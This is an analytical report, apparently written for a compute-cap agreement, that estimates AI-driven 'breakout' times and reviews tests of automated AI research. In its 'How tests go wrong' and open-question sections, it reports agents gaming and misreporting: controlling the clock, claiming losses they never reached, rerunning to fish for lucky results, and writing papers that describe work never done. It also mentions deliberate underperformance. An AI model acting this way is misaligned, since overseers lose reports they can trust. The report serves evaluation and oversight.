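A later analysis from the same research group, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that compute is probably a weak bottleneck at first. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply that unlimited labour could speed up progress only 2 to 100 times. US manufacturing, for example, has an elasticity of about 0.7, which implies a maximum speed-up of about 6 times. But these estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the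 effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

Forethought adds that more efficient methods allow more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow in that time. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the compute bottleneck, though the number of researchers also multiplied in those years, which may have hidden the bottleneck's effect.

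Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In the worked example, breakout with ten times the labour would then take 10 or 11 months, less than the 12 months needed for detection and response. Forethought also estimates a 10–40% chance that efficiency could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### When the growth rate itself changes

So far the speed-up has stayed constant throughout the breakout. In practice two effects pull it in opposite directions. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Meanwhile better methods make AI researchers more capable and cheaper to run, so more work gets done. Let *E* be efficiency relative to its level on the day of breakout, and let *x* stand for the balance of the two effects:

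*yearly growth rate = 1.79 × E^x*

If *x* is negative, ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour improves, and progress slows. If *x* is positive, progress accelerates. Adding up the time needed for each small gain gives:

*T = (1 − G^(−x)) / (1.79 × x)*

At *x* = 0 this becomes the basic formula. The table shows how much a modest *x* matters.

| Value of *x* | 100-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
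|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 4.8 years | 20 years |
| 0 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| +0.25 | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

If progress slows over time, widening the gap between lawful models and the forbidden capability from 100-fold to 10,000-fold adds about 15 years to breakout time. If progress accelerates, the same restriction adds only about six months. An initial speed-up shortens all of these times. With ten times the labour under Cobb-Douglas, a 100-fold gap takes about 18, 10 or 6 months to close.

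Researchers estimate the balance through the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery, and that AI does all the research, with a workforce that grows in proportion to efficiency. Then *x* = 1 − 1/*r*, and the two nonzero values in the table correspond to returns of 0.8 and 1.33.

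Published estimates straddle that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study from the research organization GovAI, calculates a return of 1.07 and compares it with earlier estimates. These include one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, one for computer vision from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The last column applies each central estimate to the 100-fold gap.

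| Estimate | Central return | Range | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 4.3 years |
| Tadepalli, AI models on a fixed set of tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.2 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.0 years |

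These times leave out the compute bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, growth in labour alone contributes only a third as much, and all their estimated returns fall below 1. For their language-model estimate, the time rises from the 1.0 years in the table to 4.2 years. Ho and Whitfill also doubt the data, because counts of published papers omit ideas borrowed from other fields and company headcounts omit work done at universities. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

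Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that the other estimates combine. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if the returns to both exceed 1, because many copies of a weak model cannot replace a strong one, and greater capability spreads the same compute over more tasks. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges.

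Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The finding that efficiency growth drives the uncertainty is more useful for an agreement. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If inspectors could measure only one more thing, they would learn most from how quickly AI work is becoming more efficient to run. The analysis does not cover limits from experiment or training compute, so it probably overstates how readily progress would keep accelerating under a cap.

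Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a more cautious conclusion. They multiply the strengths of the links in the feedback loop, from better methods to more capable models to more research and back to better methods. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers got no clear benefit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reported that Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, made them four times as productive. That works out to 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. In the worked example, a loop of this strength gives an *x* of about −0.44, and the 100-fold gap takes about eight years.

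They also think the loop is getting stronger, because each point gained helps research more when the model is more capable. A roughly twelvefold benefit over the same 16 points would have met their threshold.

Even a loop that meets the threshold for a while may later stall. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduced that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would double, which does little to close a 100-fold gap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on the agents fell much faster than returns to spending on human researchers.

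AI may also speed up progress mainly on tasks that software can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. A party could then improve very quickly at AI research without getting much closer to a forbidden capability that depends on other skills. But no agreement should rely on this because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a system good only at optimizing AI might still discover a more general way of learning.

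### Why past growth may overstate progress under a cap

The sixfold rate comes from a period when AI companies kept adding people and chips. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. In their calibration, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, so the return to research was about 1. Progress stayed steady because increasing effort offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

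A cap stops much of that growth. If research inputs stayed constant and AI added no labour, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. Starting from the sixfold rate, methods would be 2.8 times as efficient after a year, not six times, and a 100-fold gap would take 55 years to close. This assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that doubling effort speeds up discovery by only 41%, the gap would take about 10 years to close at the same return to research.

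The 2.6 years in the basic example therefore holds only if something replaces the lost growth in people and chips, and under a cap that would mostly have to be AI research automation. A party whose models contribute little might take decades to cross the gap, while one whose models do most of the research might take a year or two. Because the cap removes the other sources of growth, differences in automation would matter more under an agreement than they do today.

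Past rates can also understate the pace of a party that already uses strong AI agents, because most of the data behind those rates come from before agents did much research.

The size of training runs matters too. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation on small and large runs, but they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues report its results as yearly pretraining gains of 2.5-fold at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, closing a 100-fold gap would take about 5 years at frontier scale and about 11 years at small scale.

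In an extreme case, better methods would stop helping once training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past methods may have favoured large runs only because developers expected to keep scaling up. Researchers under a cap would have good reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as many university laboratories do today. Nobody knows how much such a search would find, because no leading developer has ever had to depend on one.

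### From a doubling at Anthropic to a tenfold labour speed-up

Analysts can also work back from a measured acceleration to the amount of AI labour behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this means the company's researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast.

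Effective compute grows through both training compute and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the yearly growth in effective compute. Suppose each source contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, a threefold speed-up. If methods had instead contributed two of three units, they would need to contribute five of six, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Cotra estimates 2.5- to 3-fold, and widens this to 2- to 3-fold because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

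This step is sound, but the numbers depend on how fast training compute was growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold. At those rates, methods would have to improve 2.9 to 4.3 times as fast. The factor would be closer to 2 if Anthropic's training compute grew much more slowly, which is possible given that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

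Next, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relation with equal shares for labour and experiment compute. Labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. If compute's share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, labour must rise by the cube, or 8- to 27-fold. With equal shares and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, adding labour alone could not speed up methods more than twofold. If AI labour has made Anthropic's methods improve 2.5 times as fast, that is evidence against such a tight compute bottleneck.

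Finally, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because several months of faster progress will have used up easy ideas sooner. The size of this correction is the least certain part of the argument. If the return to research is 1 and efficiency normally triples each year, six months of progress at twice the normal speed raises the labour needed to keep up that pace from 4-fold to 12-fold. At 2.5 times the normal speed, it rises from about 6-fold to more than 30-fold. So 10 is a reasonable figure, but the same reasoning supports much higher ones.

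Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. This match with the estimate above is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and the acceleration figure behind the estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1- to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. If training compute and methods had contributed equally, squaring the implied speed-up in methods would give a labour speed-up of 1.4- to 23-fold, even before any correction for harder ideas.

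The speed-up in methods is the figure in this chain to use for estimating breakout time. Using the tenfold labour figure in the basic formula would shorten the 2.6-year example to 3 months, which is far too short if experiments hold research back. Using the overall doubling would give 15 months, which is too long because the doubling includes growth in training compute that a cap would stop. A 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in methods gives 10 to 12 months, provided that the party can sustain it without more chips.

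## Tests of AI research tasks

Inspectors who cannot watch a party's research can still test its models. They would give a model a research task, some computing power and a budget, and compare its results with those of human researchers. In some existing tests, the model must write a faster training script, which a program can score. In others, it must answer an open research question, and an expert must grade the answer. Models do far better on narrow tasks like the training script than on open questions.

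### Engineering tasks with a fixed score

RE-Bench (2024) compares AI agents with human experts on seven engineering problems from machine-learning research, under the same time limits. MLE-bench enters agents in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset, and compares their results with the human leaderboards. PaperBench (2025) asks agents to reproduce published research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic scoring makes such tests objective and cheap to repeat. However, it also restricts them to work whose success a program can measure.

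A problem in the style of RE-Bench, with invented numbers, shows how this works. An agent receives a script that trains a language model in 10 minutes, a machine with several AI chips and a limit of eight hours. It must shorten the training time without making the trained model worse. At the end, a scoring program runs the agent's version, times it and tests the model it produces. A human expert's reference solution takes 4 minutes. Because other problems have other units, such as error rates, the scorers convert every result to a scale on which the original script gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1:

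*normalised score = (starting time − achieved time) / (starting time − reference time)*

An agent that cuts the time to 7 minutes scores (10 − 7) / (10 − 4), or 0.5. An agent that reaches 3 minutes beats the reference and scores 1.17.

The comparison with people depends on the time limit. Suppose that an agent and an expert get these average scores:

| Time allowed | AI agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
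| 2 hours | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 hours | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The agent would appear to perform at four times the human level if a report gave only the two-hour results, and well below the human level if it gave only the 32-hour results. These scores are invented too, but METR (2026) describes agents doing better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones in both RE-Bench and PaperBench.

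METR explains the pattern with an analogy to apple picking. An agent quickly and cheaply picks the apples it can reach, which are only certain kinds of improvement, so running it a second time adds little. A person works more slowly but can reach higher branches. A party that breaks out would have months, so results at the largest budgets are the most relevant to breakout time.

Developers still used these tests in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI reported results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as pass or fail, where a pass meant reaching the score that people reach in a given average time. METR objects that pass-or-fail reporting discards information and that many of the problems are toy versions of frontier research. Most benchmarks also have either no human results or human results for only one time limit, such as 8 or 40 hours.

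Newer tests have larger budgets. FrontierML, described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), sets 21 model-building tasks and gives the agent $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and training. Stronger agents reliably produce better models when they have more money. OpenRSI, an early-stage project that scores agents against the human training recipe they start from, plans runs of up to about 21,000 H100-hours. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is 3 × 10²² FLOP. If most of that compute went into one training run, the test would need approval under MIRI's draft agreement.

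### The expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent would improve a result as much as a person given the same money. The agent would improve the result more than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. In an earlier note, METR (2026) credited four of the recent records to AI agents. The contest resembles real pretraining research closely enough that Muon, a training method invented for it, is now widely used.

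To estimate the cost of the human labor behind this progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The contestants had spent about 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code. This gave 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the hours spent on the six records from the interviews. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

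METR then had six models try to improve on the record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had 32 H100s, and a run could cost up to about $10,000 in chips and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest. After spending $3,300, it had gained about 1.3%, as much as METR would expect from a person for the same money. At the human rate, $10,000 would bring a gain of 4%, but Opus 4.8 finished with about 1.5%.

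The dollar figure depends heavily on the estimate of what people would need to spend. If they needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR thinks the measure is more reliable for comparing models with each other, but even the ranking can change with the estimate. GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 under the lowest estimate and behind it under the other two.

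Agents that search by brute force would lose more from a compute cap than people would, unless the agents learned to use compute more economically. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to so many chips. The two human contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said they were limited by ideas rather than compute.

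The gains were also narrow. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. A party trying to close a 100-fold gap needs improvements that carry over to large models. But METR's runs don't set an upper limit on what agents can do. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues list a larger automated search by the company Prime Intellect that beat its human baseline on the same kind of task.

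The measure will eventually stop working. If an agent's returns never fall below a person's, the two curves do not cross and the horizon is undefined. METR says that once this is true throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test of whether agents can invent a method, which takes more originality than tuning an existing script. The agents had to find a new training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published human technique that lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. They had never seen the SDPO paper, had no internet access and could use 3,000 GPU-hours each.

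An agent's score is its improvement over a strong existing method, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement over that method. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35%, but its technique slowed training, and at equal training time it scored 15%. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Having good ideas was only part of the difficulty. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

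### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues designed the most direct test of independent AI research so far, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, and who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

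The two questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access. It ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps).

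The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned good ideas after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued from those few failures that no such detector could exist.

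Both agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could help train better research agents quickly. But both papers were bad, so this test cannot show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

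The test has only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, failed in much the same ways when the second question was repeated, so it is less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. The Codex agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

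*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar idea on a larger scale, mostly outside AI research. Scientists connected with US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good paper must meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its logs.

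GPT-6 Astra had the best result of any agent on the honesty check, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. It also graded all the papers, so it may have favoured its own. A single unmet condition was enough to fail a paper.

### Epoch's own staff work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including research planning, data analysis and graphic design. Its staff write a list of requirements for each task, and a model's score is the share of requirements it meets. Epoch would hand a task over to a model that scored 100%. In an earlier trial, an Epoch researcher found an article by Claude Opus 4.5 so flawed that he would have preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

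Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn that this does not mean two-thirds of the work can be automated, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

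*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November and that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Inspectors with only the index would have missed that difference. However, Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so the tasks overlap only partly with what a party would need for a breakout.

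### Which parts of research the tests cover

Economists track automation by dividing jobs into tasks, often with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. Its descriptions are too broad to track the automation of AI research, so Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, in six categories. The category for running experiments and models, for example, includes watching a training run for problems, maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping a public service reliable. Epoch rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. The ratings are Epoch's own judgments, and it suggests that internal benchmarks could replace them.

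The table applies the same approach to the tests described here. It follows the steps of a research project rather than Epoch's categories.

| Step | Tests that cover it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Epoch's staff tasks, in part | Poor; most tests supply the question |
| Forming hypotheses | Shadow evaluations, InnovationEval | A handful of cases |
| Designing experiments | Shadow evaluations, InnovationEval, Epoch's staff tasks | A handful of cases |
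| Writing and speeding up code | RE-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench, NanoGPT | Good |
| Running experiments | Most of the tests | Good on a few chips, almost none on large clusters |
| Judging results and dropping bad ideas | Shadow evaluations, Epoch's staff tasks | Poor; depends on expert graders |
| Deciding which ideas to scale up | None | None |

The steps that tests cover poorly may take much of a researcher's time. For one NanoGPT record, a 0.7% improvement, a contestant spent about 20 hours looking for the idea, 3 to 5 hours tuning it, and very little time on the code. Both contestants whom METR interviewed said that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A test that supplies the idea therefore leaves out the most time-consuming part of the work.

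Suppose judging results takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, research labour would speed up only fivefold. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal shares for labour and experiment compute, methods would then improve 2.2 times as fast, and the 2.6-year breakout from the earlier example would take about 14 months. Inspectors who tested only coding might see a much larger speed-up and predict a much shorter breakout.

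Even a complete list of human research tasks could be misleading. AIs doing research may not need to write memos to each other, for example, and Epoch notes that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all.

### How tests go wrong

A benchmark is saturated when the best models reach its maximum score and it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its staff tests because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try. A test with a pass mark at the human level saturates particularly early, because a model slightly better than a researcher gets the same result as one ten times better, even though the two would imply very different breakout times. METR delays saturation by using continuous scores and by choosing a contest in which people are still improving their results.

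Contamination occurs when a model has seen the answers in training. METR first started its NanoGPT agents from a record set in November 2024, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could name later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs and started again from a record recent enough that the models did not know the later ones. But a model may also use a remembered answer without saying so. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in later records, and METR could not establish whether it had remembered them. In InnovationEval, GPT-6 Astra never said that it was using SDPO, but it searched the provided code for that name.

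Relying on public tests in an agreement would make contamination worse, because a party could train a model on them or train it to avoid them. Shadow evaluations prevent this by using unpublished questions, but they need new questions every time and experts willing to spend days grading.

Agents sometimes cheat on the scoring. In early versions of METR's test, they tried to control the clock, report a loss they had not achieved or submit an already trained model. METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agent could not edit, and added a check that training started from an untrained model.

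Models can also cheat more subtly by exploiting random variation. If training times typically vary by about 0.5%, the fastest of 100 identical runs will usually look about 1.25% faster than average, which is nearly as large as Opus 4.8's real improvement. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

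Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating. Assistant agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case because it had instructions to check their work. Those instructions may explain the difference from Lee and colleagues' results, but the two tests also used different models and definitions, so the cause is unclear.

Contamination and cheating make a model look better than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look worse. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, computation or further training. If the score rises considerably when testers change the scaffold or allow more reasoning, the original score was too low. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and the resulting papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the experts. In the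 main runs, a fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts on one question and five on the other, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Testers may also lack access to a developer's strongest model. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model on their questions. Inspectors who tested only the public version would face the same problem. A party that wanted a low score could also make its model underperform on purpose.

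### What a score permits one to conclude about breakout

Once testers have ruled out memorization and cheating, a high score on a narrow test shows that a party can automate that kind of work. How much this shortens breakout time depends on how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a number that a program can measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. If most of the work is improving such numbers, a party could break out quickly with models that would fail every shadow evaluation.

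A high score on questions that the model had never seen would be much stronger evidence. Inspectors would then have to assume that the party could run as many capable AI researchers as its chips allowed. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in research labour gave a breakout time of 3 to 16 months, depending on how much a shortage of experiments slowed research. Several such scores, at budgets similar to a real project's, would justify planning for the short end of that range until there was better evidence on compute bottlenecks.

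A low score shows only that one model, with one scaffold and budget, failed when it worked alone. A party that broke out would have human researchers to choose the questions and discard bad results, and none of these tests measures how fast people and agents work together. Opus 4.8 failed both shadow evaluations in the summer of 2026, yet by October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was probably using stronger internal models, and people were certainly directing them. Inspectors therefore cannot infer a long breakout time from failures at independent research unless they also know how much the models help the people who use them.

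## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

A test like RE-Bench scores a model in units that apply only to that test. METR's time horizon puts many kinds of tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It would suit inspectors because it gives them one figure in familiar units, with several years of history for comparison. But they would need several assumptions to turn that figure into a research speed-up, and more to estimate a breakout time.

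### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Those that Kwa and colleagues describe range from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to an eight-hour job speeding up trading software. Converting data from one format to another, from examples alone, takes 56 minutes.

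METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have too few successful attempts to give a reliable time.

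Next, the model attempts each task on its own, usually six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating and correct the scores, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

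*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

*80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)*

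Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four lengths of task, with these invented results:

| Length of task | Observed success | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 37% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 18% |

The best fit has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.744. The 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.744), or about 19 minutes, less than a sixth as long. The gap is so wide because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks. A slope of 1 would put the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a slope of 0.5 would put it at a sixteenth.

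Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap can be wider in later models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 50% horizon was a record, but an inspector who cared about reliable work would have seen little progress.

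A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate varies widely between tasks of the same length. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks. But the model seems unlikely to solve some tasks however many times it tries, so a party could not make up for a short horizon just by running more copies.

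### From 50 minutes to a work week

The March 2025 paper covered 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR moved to a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The estimated growth rate rose from about threefold to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Models soon outgrew the new version too. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from an updated suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks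 that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Model | METR's result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours |

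To convert a doubling time into yearly growth, one counts the doublings in a year:

*yearly growth = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)*

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 10-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. The table roughly agrees with the faster rate. It shows a rise from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months, which is 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings of about 3.6 months each. However, the last figure comes from a different suite.

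Horizons would probably grow more slowly under a compute cap, because some of their growth comes from larger training runs. Tadepalli estimates that better methods account for 46% of the growth in effective compute, with a range of 31% to 71%. If horizons depend on effective compute, and methods kept improving at their old pace while training compute stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen to about 8 months, with a range of 5 to 12 months. Automating AI research could shorten it again.

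### Tasks that need judgment

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that no program can check, such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mostly on tests of programming and mathematics, so the speed-up might not extend to other kinds of work.

METR's November update therefore includes tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI that METR could use in its research. METR staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

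METR's ratings of the designs show progress that this pass-or-fail result misses. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", although nobody at METR would use the results.

Designing an evaluation is close to the experimental design that AI researchers do, so these results are more relevant to breakout than another coding score. They suggest that a party would still need people for some of the work of deciding which experiments get chips. But there are few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Inspectors could not use these tasks to predict when a party will stop needing people for that work.

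### How far off a horizon can be

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons take 13 months to grow by that much. If an agreement allowed 12 months to detect and respond to a breakout, the uncertainty about a single model's horizon would cover that entire period.

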